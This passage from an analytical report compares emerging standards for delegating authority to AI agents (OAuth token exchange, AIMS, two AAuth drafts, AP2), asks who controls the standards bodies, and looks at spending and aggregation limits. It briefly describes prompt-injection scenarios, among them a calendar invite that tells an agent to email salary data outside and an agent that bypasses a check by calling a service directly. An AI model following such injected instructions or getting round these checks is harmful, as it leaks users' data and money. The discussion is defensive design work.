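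Splitting the work helps more with discovery than with delegation. Discovery was easy to separate, and a delay there does limited harm because companies that already cooperate can exchange addresses. But the other efforts rely on delegation. Eckel noted that the AIMS draft refers readers to OAuth for the mechanics of delegation. Suresh Krishnan, one of agentproto's proponents, expected OAuth to settle what an agent is authorized to do, and AUDIT would have to record delegations in whatever form the OAuth group chooses. The IETF could therefore make good progress on everything else and still be waiting for that group to decide how an agent passes on part of its authority.

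## The competing designs for delegating authority to an agent, as of December 2026

Suppose the Lisbon traveller's assistant delegates the booking to a travel company's hotel agent, which books a room through a hotel chain's reservation service. The hotel chain has never dealt with the assistant. Before it accepts the booking, it needs to know whose authority the hotel agent is using and what that authority allows. Engineers disagree about whether OAuth can carry this information or agents need a new protocol.

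### Two hops with OAuth token exchange

OAuth Token Exchange, an extension the IETF published in 2020, covers part of the problem. A program sends the token it received, along with proof of its own identity, to an authorization server and gets back a new token for the next service.

When the assistant calls the hotel agent, it might present a token like this one (real tokens give the expiry as a count of seconds):

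```
{
  "iss":   "login.assistant.example",
  "sub":   "traveller-4821",
  "act":   { "sub": "assistant" },
  "aud":   "hotel-agent.travel.example",
  "scope": "hotel.search hotel.book",
  "exp":   "15:00"
}
```

The issuer ("iss") signs the token. The subject ("sub") is the person whose authority it carries, and the actor ("act") is the agent using that authority. Only the audience ("aud") should accept the token. The last two lines give the scope and the expiry.

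The hotel agent then exchanges this token for one that the hotel chain accepts:

```
{
  "iss":   "login.hotel.example",
  "sub":   "traveller-4821",
  "act":   { "sub": "hotel-agent",
             "act": { "sub": "assistant" } },
  "aud":   "reservations.hotel.example",
  "scope": "hotel.book",
  "exp":   "14:20"
}
```

The second token looks reassuring. Its scope is narrower, it expires sooner, and the nested actor entry shows that the hotel agent is working for the assistant. But the reservation service can verify only that the hotel chain's own authorization server signed it. By this point, several things are missing or depend on that server's word:

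- The handover. The reservation service never sees the first token or its signature, so it can't check that the assistant hired the hotel agent. Token Exchange treats earlier actors as background information and tells services not to base access decisions on them.
- The original limits. The reservation service can't compare "hotel.book" with the scope of the first token. It has to trust the issuer to have enforced attenuation, and Token Exchange leaves that to the issuer's policy.
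- The purpose. Neither token mentions three days in Lisbon or 900 euros.
- The traveller. "traveller-4821" is an account at the assistant's login system and may mean nothing to the hotel chain.
- Later changes. If the traveller dismisses the assistant at 14:05, the second token still works until 14:20 unless someone warns the hotel chain.

An issuer can also leave out the actors altogether, because Token Exchange allows impersonation as well as delegation.

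### AIMS treats agents as workloads

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose that companies treat an agent as a workload and give it an identity through the same systems as ordinary servers. Their Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) combines existing standards and defines no new protocol. The July 2026 text, the last before the WIMSE group adopted the work, sets out these layers, from the bottom up:

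| Layer | What it does | Main standards |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Gives each agent exactly one unique name | WIMSE identifiers, including those of SPIFFE |
| Credentials | Tie the name to a cryptographic key | Certificates and WIMSE tokens |
| Provisioning | Checks the agent's software and surroundings, then issues and renews credentials | SPIFFE |
| Authentication | Lets the agent prove that it holds the key | Mutual TLS and signed messages |
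| Authorization | Decides what the agent may access | OAuth |
| Monitoring and remediation | Records what happened and cuts access when risks change | OpenID's Shared Signals Framework |
| Policy | Sets the rules for the other layers | Left to each organisation |

Compliance, which means checking the whole system against its policy, is also up to each organisation. Each layer depends on the ones below it. For example, a rule that the hotel agent may book rooms gives no protection if any program can impersonate the hotel agent.

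Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern", partly because a key doesn't identify its holder and is hard to replace. In AIMS, agents instead receive short-lived credentials that renew automatically. This would rule out the static keys that many MCP servers rely on. Kasselman and colleagues also require the program around the language model to hold the credentials and never give the model access to them, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model reveal them.

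For delegation, AIMS uses an OAuth token that identifies one agent and one user. When the next service belongs to another company, the agent exchanges its token for a signed grant and presents that grant to the other company's authorization server, which issues a second token. The hotel agent could get its second token this way. But AIMS adds no format for recording which agents held the authority earlier, and no way for the hotel chain to check that the authority was narrowed.

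AIMS also leaves a gap between what the traveller asks for and what the agent requests. Kasselman and colleagues call the task a "mission" and expect the agent to work out which permissions it needs before it asks for them. The draft doesn't cover how the agent turns "Lisbon for under 900 euros" into a list of scopes. Otsuka and colleagues called OWASP's Top 10 "directional", and that label would partly fit AIMS too, which is quite specific about credentials but much vaguer about what an agent should be allowed to do.

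### The drafts that AIMS relies on

Other drafts do much of the delegation work in AIMS, each in a different part of the chain.

Identity assertion grants, the method behind Okta's Cross App Access, let an agent use a person's existing login to get access to another company's systems. They suit cases where all the authorization servers trust the same identity provider, but those of the Lisbon traveller's assistant, airline and hotel may not have one in common.

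Transaction tokens work inside a single company. The hotel chain's reservation service may consist of several programs that check availability, set the price and charge the card. If these programs passed the hotel agent's access token to one another, a thief who found it in a log could make another booking. The service can instead exchange the access token for a short-lived transaction token, which is valid only for this booking at, say, 240 euros. Changing the amount to 2,400 euros would make the transaction token unusable.

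Lombardo's *Assembly Required* lists several newer drafts that address gaps in AIMS. One adds the acting agent and its operating limits to a transaction token. Another lets a company use a transaction token to get access at a different company. A third would send a warning when a workload's credentials change or someone withdraws trust in it. Carleton's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) adapts AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer. Carleton works at Anthropic, which runs such a platform.

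Under AIMS, clicking "yes" in the agent's own window does not count as authorization, since a faulty agent could ignore or fake the click. The authorization server has to confirm the approval, for example by sending a notification to the user's phone. An existing OpenID protocol can do this, but the agent has to start the process, which doesn't work well when the need for approval becomes clear only partway through a job.

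Lombardo describes a draft that gives this job to the service. If the hotel agent tries to book a nonrefundable room, the reservation service could reply with a signed challenge. The agent would pass the challenge to the authorization server, which would get the traveller's approval and issue a token for only that booking.

### A new protocol called AAuth

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) would replace much more. The 164-page September version assumes that an agent will often meet services it has never dealt with. Every running copy of an agent has its own identifier and key and signs every request. A service can verify the signature without any earlier registration, and a stolen token is useless without the key.

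The main addition is a person server, which represents the user and which the user chooses. For the Lisbon trip, it could work like this:

1. Mission. The assistant writes a description of the trip, and the traveller approves it at the person server.
2. Introduction. The person server gives the assistant a token that tells the travel company whom it is acting for. This token grants no permissions.
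3. Request. The travel company replies with a signed statement of the access that the assistant needs.
4. Decision. The assistant takes the statement to the person server, which compares it with the mission and with what the assistant has done so far. It asks the traveller if necessary, then issues an access token.
5. Next hop. The hotel agent goes to the same person server, presents the token it received from the assistant as evidence, and repeats steps 2 to 4 for the hotel chain.

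The person server therefore evaluates both hops. It also gives the hotel chain a separate identifier for the traveller, so the hotel chain and the travel company can't match their records by account number. If the hotel chain has its own policy server, the person server requests the access token from that server.

Hardt rejects two features that engineers often want from delegation. One is the nested list of actors, which Hardt removed from AAuth because a service already knows who is calling it, has no relationship with the agents further back in the chain and cannot evaluate them. The person server keeps the record instead.

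AAuth does not require strict attenuation, the rule that a second agent's permissions must be a subset of the first agent's. Hardt gives the example of a flight-booking service that asks a payment processor to charge a card, which neither the user nor the original agent could do directly. A strict rule would block that step. One could answer that the booking service already has its own right to use the processor, so the user isn't delegating that right. Strict attenuation would keep a mistake at the second hop within the limits of the first grant, whereas AAuth relies on the person server to detect a request that goes too far.

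Someone reviewing an agent's requests, or software doing so for them, may well notice things that a scope cannot express. Hardt gives the example, "is booking a $10,000 flight reasonable for planning a weekend trip?" Hardt argues that attempts to make such judgements machine-readable across many services have failed because the companies couldn't agree on what the terms meant. AAuth therefore keeps the mission in ordinary language and lets a person, or software acting for that person, judge each request. The person doesn't have to be available throughout, because the person server can hold a request for hours until they answer.

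The mission is optional, and the protocol does not enforce its list of approved tools, because an agent's use of a local tool is visible only to the agent's own software. Hardt calls the token for a remote service "the only hard control AAuth offers".

Shops may also dislike that, when a person server is involved, the AAuth tokens they read do not name the agent or its maker. Hardt wants customers to be able to change agents without losing their relationship with the shop, and wants to stop shops from favouring particular agents. But shops such as Amazon want to know whose agent is visiting, which is the purpose of Web Bot Auth. To take the agent's maker into account under AAuth, a shop would need to run its own policy server, which does receive the agent's credentials.

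### The other AAuth is for telephone calls

*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) addresses a much narrower case, in which a company's AI agent answers its customer-service line. The caller is present but can't use an OAuth consent screen over the phone. Companies have usually given such software a powerful account that can access every customer's records. Rosenberg and White warn that a language model in charge of such an account might invent a customer's identity or be tricked, and send one person's money or medicine to another.

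In their design, the agent asks for several personal details, such as a full name, a date of birth and the last four digits of a social security number. The authorization server looks for a matching customer and issues a token for that customer only. If the model mistakes April 3 for March 4, the details probably won't match any customer, and the server won't issue a token.

That protects against random errors but much less against an impostor who has bought the victim's details, a problem telephone agents already have with human callers.

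Rosenberg and White's AAuth draft assumes that the company has registered the agent in advance. The sample request uses a fixed client secret, which Kasselman and colleagues advise against. An employee has to approve requests for sensitive actions, and sees the agent's stated reason word for word alongside the service's own description of each permission. The reason helps the employee decide, but a manipulated agent could supply a convincing one. The draft expired in April 2026, and part of its token flow still reads "Details to be filled in".

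### How the designs compare

| | AIMS | Hardt's AAuth | Rosenberg and White's AAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several hops | Exchanges tokens between companies; adds no format for the chain | The person server evaluates every hop | Not covered |
| Revocation | Alerts to companies that subscribe | The person server cancels tokens along the chain | Not covered; the sample token lasts 15 minutes |
| Human approval | Through the authorization server; approval during a job needs more work | Through the person server, even hours later | An employee approves sensitive actions |
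| Audit | Each organisation keeps its own logs, with required contents | The person server keeps a log of each mission | No log format |
| Deployment | Many parts in wide use, others still drafts | Four implementations, all "exploratory" | Expired draft |

Identity assertion grants and transaction tokens appear in the AIMS column because AIMS uses them to carry authority between and within companies. They don't replace its rules on alerts and logs.

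AIMS and Hardt's AAuth handle revocation more similarly than they appear to in the table. In both, a service learns that a token has been revoked only if it can receive the message. If the hotel chain doesn't listen for revocations, the hotel agent can keep using its token until it expires. That takes at most an hour in AAuth, but AIMS sets no comparable maximum for access tokens. Once a company receives a revocation message, AIMS requires it to stop relying on the old authorization without undue delay.

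Audit differs more. Kasselman and colleagues require logs that reveal tampering and that record at least these details:

- the agent and the person it acted for
- the service, the requested action and the decision
- the time and a tracking number
- the risk information behind the decision
- any later revocation and its cause

To reconstruct the Lisbon booking, an investigator would need such logs from the assistant's maker, the travel company and the hotel chain, with matching tracking numbers. Under AAuth, the traveller's person server would already have the history of requests. But it would also have a record of every hotel, clinic and bank it had authorized the agent to use, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

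### Assemble the old standards or start again?

The two sides describe agents in similar terms but disagree about whether agents require a new foundation for delegating authority. Lombardo writes that an agent chooses its tools while running and that a single task routinely crosses several companies. Hardt likewise contrasts agents with traditional software, whose developers know in advance which services it will call.

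Lombardo argues that the field has "an assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. Lombardo says new proposals kept reinventing token formats and even the idea of workload identity, although engineers had spent most of two decades building and testing tools for the same jobs. Reusing those tools would also avoid the long changeover that Kasselman warned the OAuth group about.

Some evidence supports Lombardo. OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' software connect with short-lived workload credentials instead of API keys, which shows that the lower layers of AIMS work in real products. But checking what a traveller allowed two agents to do is a harder problem, and this doesn't show that a hotel chain can do it. Lombardo goes too far in telling practitioners, "The standards are written," because transaction tokens and identity assertion grants are still drafts, and the same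 article lists several newer drafts to fill the gaps.

Hardt, who edited OAuth 2.0, mainly objects that the protocol gives a program no identity of its own outside each authorization server, expects the program to register in advance, and issues tokens that work for whoever holds them. For example, MCP uses Dynamic Client Registration, which gives the same agent a different identifier at every server.

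By September 2026 that example was partly out of date, because MCP was replacing dynamic registration with metadata documents, which give a program the same identifier everywhere. OAuth also has ways to tie a token to a key, as Hardt acknowledges, although many services don't use them. The objections about registration and stolen tokens therefore apply more to how companies have used OAuth than to what it can do.

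Another of Hardt's objections is harder to answer with an extension. An OAuth authorization server acts on behalf of the service that holds the data. It can ask the traveller for consent, but no party in the standard flow represents the traveller across the airline, the hotel and the bank. An employer can fill that role for its staff, as companies do with Okta or Microsoft. A private person has no such representative, and AAuth at least proposes one.

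Others share some of these doubts. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a draft from engineers at China Mobile, Huawei and the Chinese internet registry CNNIC, reports "fundamental mismatches" between agents' needs and OAuth with its common extensions. Yet one of the engineers, C. P. Liu of Huawei, evidently still wants to reuse existing work, having also co-written *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), which applies existing workload identity work to agents.

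Flanagan suggests looking at the separate jobs an architecture has to do, such as recording intent, establishing identity, gathering evidence and applying policy. In these terms, AIMS is strongest on identity, while the most original part of AAuth concerns intent and supervision. A company could use parts of both. Under Hardt's design, a service can keep its existing OAuth tokens and wrap them in AAuth's signatures, so it would not have to replace everything at once.

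AAuth's harder problem may be finding companies to run person servers and getting services to trust them. In AAuth's simplest form, any person server can vouch for a user to any service without a prior agreement. A newspaper might accept that for a subscriber's login, but a bank would probably want to know who runs the server and who pays if it approves the wrong transfer.

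## Who could capture each body, compared

Whether companies end up using AIMS, AAuth or something else depends partly on who controls the bodies that choose between them. A rule-making body is captured when the firms its rules affect control it and use that control to their own advantage. Both conditions are necessary, because a company can dominate a group and still write rules that suit everyone, and a sensible rule may happen to profit the firm that proposed it.

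A company can gain control in four ways, and each would leave different evidence:

- Holding the seats. Its employees occupy the posts that approve a text. Voting records would point to capture if they kept voting for their employer's interests against the technical advice.
- Supplying the labour. It pays the people who write and review, until unpaid participants can't keep up. Signs of capture would be outsiders' objections that nobody answered, and text that moved towards the company's products as a result.
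- Setting the agenda. It influences which problems a group takes up. The evidence would be proposals that stalled despite good support, and that would have cost the company money.
- Shipping the default implementation. So many people depend on its software that others copy what the software does, whatever the standard says. Facebook's outdated version of OAuth had this effect in 2012. To show capture, someone would also have to show that the company gained from the difference.

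A list of who holds which post shows only exposure, meaning that capture would be possible.

### Six bodies side by side

The AAIF row describes how MCP changes, since MCP is the foundation's most widely used protocol.

| Body | Who may propose | Who decides | Who can remove the deciders | Who pays | How long a text takes | What force it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone | Working groups by rough consensus, then the IESG | A randomly drawn recall committee, for the IESG | Sponsors and donors; employers pay many participants | Often years; more than three for OAuth 2.0 | Voluntary |
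| OpenID Foundation | Members, and others who sign its intellectual property agreement | Members, by vote | Nobody needs to, since the whole membership votes | Members, through dues | Six months for its 2025 paper on agents; a specification also needs a vote | Voluntary |
| OWASP | Any volunteer | Project leaders, after expert review | OWASP, as the project's host | Sponsors, many of them security firms | Ten months from the agent threat catalogue to the Top 10 | None by itself; buyers and auditors can require it |
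| NIST | Its staff; anyone may comment | Its officials | The US government | US taxpayers | More than a year so far for the agent overlays | Voluntary for companies; some texts bind federal agencies |
| AAIF (MCP) | Anyone who finds a sponsor (a single maintainer until November 2026, a working group since then) | Core maintainers, subject to the lead maintainers' veto | Lead maintainers can remove core maintainers; nobody can remove lead maintainers | Member companies | Four months for one small change | Voluntary, but hard to avoid |
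| Payment networks | The network and its partners | The network | Its board and shareholders | Banks and shops, through fees | As long as the company likes | Contracts bind banks and shops; new protocols may start as optional |

A payment network already owns the rules it profits from, so "capture" applies better to the FIDO Alliance, whose payments group has chairs from Visa and Mastercard.

Companies can influence NIST by submitting comments and supplying labour and products, although they have no seats to win there. The NCCoE builds its example systems from commercial products, so a product that appears in the published guide could become the default choice for cautious buyers. OWASP is open to anyone who volunteers, and security firms have an obvious reason to let their staff do so. At the OpenID Foundation, every member can vote on a finished specification, but by then the people who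 wrote it have settled most of the details.

### The IETF draws lots

The IETF has the most elaborate protection against a group taking control by filling leadership seats. Each year it randomly draws ten people from volunteers who qualify, for example by having attended three of the past five meetings. This nominating committee chooses members of the IESG, which approves standards, and the Internet Architecture Board, which sets long-term technical direction. Most of them serve two-year terms. Bucknall and colleagues explain that 20 eligible participants can petition to remove a leader early. The IETF then draws a recall committee in the same way, and three-quarters of its members must agree to the removal.

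This selection process, which has no equivalent in MCP, is hard to rig. A company whose employees make up a tenth of the volunteers can expect about one of the ten places, and it can't know in advance which employee will get it.

But the lottery protects only the top posts. Working groups write the documents, and an employer can pay someone to do that full-time. In a survey published in the IETF's snapshot of 2025, 53.3% of respondents came from business, 22.2% from academia, 9.2% from civil society and 8.3% from government. Even the lottery slightly favours people whose employers pay for them to attend meetings, although 43% of that year's registrations were remote.

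*The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) measured how far a small group dominates the IETF's work. It used more than two million emails, sent to the IETF's public lists between 2000 and 2019, to map who replied to whom, and ranked people by how often they linked others who had no direct contact. Between 2010 and 2019, the top 10% on this measure wrote or co-wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts, depending on the year. The most prolific 10% of authors would presumably account for a larger share, because the ranking is based on people's connections on the mailing lists rather than the number of drafts they wrote.

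Ten organisations employed 342 of the 915 most influential authors in 2015–2019, and about 253 of those 342 worked for Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper. Working groups were more likely to adopt a draft if one of its authors worked at Cisco, AT&T or Juniper, and less likely if one worked at China Mobile, even in a statistical model that included the authors' influence on the lists. This could be favouritism, or Cisco may hire people who know what a working group will accept. The model predicted adoption only moderately well.

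The community became less dependent on its core. In 2000–2004, removing the top 5% of participants would have cut the main network of correspondents by more than half. By 2015–2019, a cut that large would have required removing the top 15%. But Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of IETF affiliations*, followed participants' employers up to 2023 and found that the diversity of organisations had stopped growing and by some measures was falling. Their slides summarise the trend as fewer people and less activity, with about the same concentration. These data predate the rush of agent proposals, which may have changed who takes part.

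Some people can attend and still have little influence. Corinne Cath, an anthropologist who studied the IETF from the inside, argues in *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally* (2026) that its culture favours certain people, ways of speaking and employers. Cath says its confrontational style puts women and non-commercial participants at a disadvantage. Cath holds a post at the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 and so has a stake in giving civil society more say, but the IETF's 2025 community survey also found uneven participation, with women's share of regular participation at 9.82%, up from 5.42% a year earlier.

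### Who employs the authors of the agent drafts

Four of the 2026 drafts on agents' identity and permissions give a rough picture of who is doing the work. Three are AIMS, Carleton's adaptation of it, and Ni and Liu's draft applying workload identity to agents. The fourth, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), combines OAuth extensions so that a service can check precise rules instead of broad scopes. For example, a rule could let an agent add an item to a shopping cart only if the item costs no more than 50.

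| Draft | Authors' employers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, July 2026 text (Kasselman and colleagues) | Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI, Okta | Since adopted by the WIMSE group |
| Authorization framework (Liu and colleagues) | Alibaba (three authors), Cisco, Okta | Individual draft |
| Workload identity for agents (Ni and Liu) | Huawei (two authors) | Individual draft |
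| Workload Authorization Grant (Carleton) | Anthropic | Individual draft |

That makes 14 author credits for 13 people, since Aaron Parecki of Okta appears twice, and ten employers, all of them companies. Cloud and networking firms account for seven credits, identity and security vendors for five, and OpenAI and Anthropic for one each. (The categories overlap, because Alibaba, for one, also develops AI models.)

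The count shows which companies think this work is worth an engineer's time, and that nobody from a consumer group, a university or a public agency helped write these four texts. It can't show that an employer told an author what to write, or that the result harms anyone else. The count also depends on which drafts are included. Including Chen and colleagues' gap analysis would add an author from China's internet registry, and one IETF wiki page lists two more Huawei engineers as presenters of a draft on agents' OAuth scopes.

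The text of a draft is better evidence of capture than its list of authors. AIMS requires every agent to have an identifier and credentials that expire, which benefits companies that sell systems for issuing them. But it doesn't require a particular method of checking an agent's software before issuing a credential, and it treats special security hardware as optional. Authors who wanted to lock in their own products would probably have been less flexible.

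Some people hold several roles at once. Pieter Kasselman, the lead author of AIMS, was also one of WIMSE's two chairs in April 2026, according to Potaroo's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, a copy of the group's page. WIMSE later adopted AIMS. Kasselman may not have ruled on the adoption, since the other chair, Justin Richer, could have done so. According to the IETF's minutes of the June OAuth meeting, Parecki and Kasselman were also talking to the organisers of the proposed groups on discovery and agent communication, to keep those groups out of authentication and authorization. These talks avoid duplicate work, but they also give two people a way to influence the agenda of several groups.

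### What each group stands to gain

Suppose these groups had to agree on what should happen when the Lisbon agent finds at two in the morning that it needs access to a loyalty account. Model developers sell agents that finish jobs, so they would probably want the agent to carry on, or to have asked for broad permission at the start. Identity vendors would want a central policy to govern access, because they charge for managing such policies. Cloud firms would gain if the agent's credentials came from their platforms, since that makes it harder for customers to leave. Security firms sell monitoring, so they would want someone to watch the request.

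Governments have mixed motives. NIST's aims for agents are security, wide adoption and American leadership. A strict rule on waking the traveller might help security but hurt the other two.

These guesses are based on what each organisation sells or wants, but engineers don't always act on those interests. For example, AIMS has an author at OpenAI, yet it says that a click in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorization, which is inconvenient for OpenAI because it makes such windows.

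### Who is missing

The traveller might have other questions, such as whether they can cancel everything at once, who pays if the agent books the wrong week, and whether they can read what they agreed to. Few people in these groups have the job of asking these questions.

Civil society made up 9.2% of survey respondents, more than governments did. But the IETF had 138 active working groups at the end of 2025, and George Fletcher estimated that following the work on agents alone meant taking part in about six. A digital rights organisation with one engineer can't do that, whereas Cisco or Huawei can send a different person to each group. Consumer Reports is a member of the AAIF but has no vote.

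Small developers can submit proposals, but they usually learn about a rule when they have to implement it. This happened with MCP's March 2025 rules, which made tool developers responsible for an identity service.

The CNCF, a sibling fund of the AAIF, already has a partial remedy. It reserves a technical advisory board for members that use its software but don't sell it, and Bucknall and colleagues list this among the features the AAIF lacks. A similar board would give airlines and banks a say on agents, but their customers would still depend on those companies to represent them.

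### Expertise, speed and rivalry

Defenders of the current arrangements can fairly say that companies have the expertise. Someone who has run a login system for millions of people knows which designs break. Khare and colleagues found that the IETF's most influential participants tended to be its most experienced, and that they worked on more subjects than others did. This is a good reason to let company engineers write drafts, but a much weaker reason to make a standards body's leaders impossible to remove. The IETF has both corporate expertise and a recall procedure.

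Speed is a better argument for concentrated power, particularly when a flaw is already putting people at risk. Participants in the IETF's survey rated the timeliness of its RFCs as "Poor" for the fifth year running. Bucknall and colleagues weigh speed against representation using political science's distinction between input legitimacy, where the people affected have a say, and output legitimacy, where the results serve them. A small group could serve people well without giving them much say. But it could also reject a fix quickly, and even if it approved one, thousands of developers would still have to install it.

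The argument that rival firms check one another has some support too. Mark Nottingham says in *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards* (2026) that powerful companies try to steer the work, but that competitors and independent experts examine their proposals closely. AIMS fits this description because Okta and Ping Identity sell competing products, and neither would be likely to accept a text that worked only with the other's.

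Rivals check each other less effectively when they want the same thing. Okta and Ping Identity would both gain if every agent needed a managed identity, and OpenAI and Anthropic would both gain if agents interrupted their users less often. Scrutinizing proposals also doesn't stop companies from refusing to implement a standard, which Nottingham thinks is how they exercise the most power. Nottingham recalls an engineer from a very large technology company announcing that its product would not support a specification, implying that the working group shouldn't bother with it. Engineers often have good reasons to refuse, so an outsider may struggle to tell a technical objection from a commercial one.

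### Exposed, but not shown to be captured

None of this shows that any company has captured one of the six bodies. Eran Hammer's complaint about enterprise firms and OAuth 2.0 comes closest to describing capture, but the group's chair disputed it.

There may soon be better evidence on some of the bodies. MCP's sponsors now have to publish tallies and reasons, which will let outsiders check for a pattern in what the maintainers accept and reject. The IETF's mailing lists are public, and anyone can compare the AIMS text that WIMSE adopted with later versions and see whose objections changed it. Payment networks make their rules largely in private, so a lack of proven favouritism there is much less reassuring.

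## Whether these standards limit how far agents act on their own

Control of the standards bodies matters more if their standards decide how much agents can do. The argument that they do is that a service can enforce only limits that can be written in a form software can check, and that most people keep a product's default settings. The limits a standard can express and the defaults in common software would then determine in practice how freely agents can act, without a law or a public vote.

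When a standard can't express a limit, agents can end up freer than anyone intended. Ordinary OAuth scopes, for example, can't express "search freely, ask before buying", so a shop can only grant permission to buy or withhold it. If the shop grants it, the agent can buy without asking the user. If the shop withholds it, the agent can't buy even when the user approves.

### Six ways to limit an agent

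| Lever | What current texts require or recommend | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | MCP recommends that clients request only what they need | Whoever writes the server's list of scopes |
| Token lifetime | AAuth sets a maximum of one hour; AIMS requires credentials to expire but sets no maximum for access tokens; AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that fits the task | Mostly the operator of the authorization server |
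| Step-up authorization | MCP recommends it for clients that act for a user | The server, which issues the challenge, and the client's developer |
| Spending cap | OAuth defines none; AP2 can carry one, and payment companies must then check it | The user who signs the limits |
| Delegation depth | MCP's rules cover one hop; AP2 leaves delegation between agents for later | The deployer |
| Revocation | AIMS requires companies that receive a revocation message to act on it; AAuth's person server can cancel tokens along a chain | Services, which have to be listening |

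The Model Context Protocol (MCP) entries apply only if a developer supports authorization, which is still optional. For those who do, the strictest rules in the July 2026 text concern whether a token is valid. A server must reject a token that has expired or that belongs to another server. Limits on what a valid token permits are mostly recommendations.

One example is the fallback in which a client requests every scope on the server's published list. The text describes that list as the minimum for basic functions, so the fallback does little harm if the server's developer keeps the list short.

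How long access lasts depends on a similar kind of trust. A program describes itself when it registers, and a Model Context Protocol proposal on refresh tokens warns that a malicious program could claim to support them to get long-lived access. Authorization servers may, but don't have to, run extra checks, such as comparing the program's domain with an approved list.

Even step-up authorization doesn't always involve a person. WorkOS distinguishes MCP's version, which checks whether the program may do something, from a separate IETF standard that checks whether the human is still there. It also mentions developers' reports that some clients with a valid refresh token never show the user the step-up challenge. A refresh token can't widen access, so the agent presumably gets stuck in such cases, which is a kind of accidental limit.

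### Fifty purchases at $200 each

Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $200 per purchase and sets no limit on the total. The agent could make 50 purchases at $200 each, spending $10,000, and a service that checks each purchase separately would approve them all. An attacker's hidden instructions might cause this, or the agent might keep repeating an order because the confirmation never arrives. A total limit of $1,000 would stop the agent after the fifth purchase.

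Ordinary OAuth would not stop an agent from overspending across several purchases, because a scope names a kind of action and nothing in the framework adds up amounts. MCP's access rules don't count purchases either. OWASP and NIST can advise a company to set a budget, but their advice doesn't reach the bank in a form it can check.

Of these standards, AP2 comes closest to limiting how far agents act on their own. Eco reports that an open payment mandate can include a budget as well as a range of amounts, and that a mandate for repeated purchases can set a maximum number of purchases. The budget is separate from the range, so it presumably covers the total. A user could then sign a limit of $200 per purchase and $1,000 overall, or allow at most five purchases. The provider of the payment credentials must check the signed limits before it releases a credential.

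This works only if the user signs a total. In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandate and the user approves it on a screen that no language model may control. The screen protects the user from an agent that shows one text and submits another. It helps less if the agent leaves out the budget and the user doesn't notice. AP2's rule against overlapping mandates doesn't help much either, because it relies on an agent that the specification treats as "a potential attacker".

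Someone also has to track the agent's total spending. A shop sees only its own sales, so the credential provider is better placed to do this, at least if every purchase goes through it. Even then, if $300 of the budget remains and the provider checks two simultaneous $200 purchases against that same balance, it approves both and the agent overspends by $100. Blackburn and colleagues, whose company sells payment controls, propose reserving the money before issuing the credential, so that only $100 would be available when the provider checks the second purchase.

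No finished standard discussed here would therefore stop the 50 purchases. AP2 could, but it is at version 0.2 and FIDO's working groups are still developing it. The user's bank may already be able to stop them with a $1,000 card limit, which works whether or not the bank knows that an agent is shopping and, for a single card, is simpler than any of the new controls.

### What the September 2026 review found missing

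Spending is easy to limit because dollar amounts can be added up. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources, chosen from about 180 candidates, on how systems decide whether an agent may use a tool. It proposes seven requirements and applies them to three arrangements: MCP with OAuth inside one organisation, Amazon's agent platform Bedrock Agents, and a job that passes between agents at two companies.

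| Requirement | Meaning | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Two companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Every action leads back to a verified chain of people and agents | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Explicit delegation | The grant states its permitted actions, purpose and bounds | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Attenuation | Authority can only shrink as agents pass it on | None | None | None |
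| Aggregation bounds | The task limits the combined effect of many permitted actions | None | None | None |
| Temporal validity | Permission ends or changes with the task | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Runtime enforcement | A control outside the model checks each action before it happens | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Nobody can quietly alter the record of who authorized what | Partial | Substantial | None |

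Surapani and colleagues name runtime enforcement and aggregation bounds as the main unresolved gaps. Two of the three arrangements score well on runtime enforcement, but they check each call without looking at what came before. They can miss the combinations that OWASP warned about, such as reading a salary file and then emailing it. Research systems can catch some of these sequences, but no standard requires every agent to pass through such a check.

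The check's location also matters. In one of the review's examples, a calendar invitation contains a hidden instruction to send salary information to an outside address. A check next to the agent can detect that the instruction came from the invitation, but a second agent might bypass it by calling the email service directly. A check at the email service is harder to bypass, but it has access only to a valid token and an outside recipient, so it has to block all outside mail or let this message through. Surapani and colleagues therefore want checks in both places.

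Aggregation here mostly means combining information. An assistant that may read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts could work out a relationship that none of them reveals alone. Databases have a similar problem, because a series of individually harmless statistical queries can expose one person's record. None of the ten families of mechanisms in the review scored above "partial" on this requirement. A budget doesn't help, because nobody has a unit for measuring how much an agent has learned.

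The review is, by its own description, a structured narrative review, not a systematic one, and its authors wrote the requirements that they then used for scoring. Two of them scored the mechanisms separately and initially disagreed on nine of 70 ratings, which suggests the scoring was consistent but doesn't show that they chose the right requirements. The row of "none" for the two-company arrangement describes an illustration they put together from protocol documents, not a product that anyone tested. Their comparison of standards also omits AP2, so the finding on aggregation is much better supported for information than for spending.

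*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes research systems that do keep a running total. Bounded Agents records a session's history and budget and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. ToolFence checks whether tool calls stay within a budget. Zhou and Zhang contrast such fine-grained controls with MCP and A2A, which standardize only coarse scopes. Engineers can evidently build some aggregate limits, but an agent's developer can't assume that another company's service will support them. The guarantee in Bounded Agents also assumes that the system decides on one action at a time, much like the $300 budget above.

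### How people approve what agents ask for

Many of these limits eventually depend on a person to approve or refuse an action. The best measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer.

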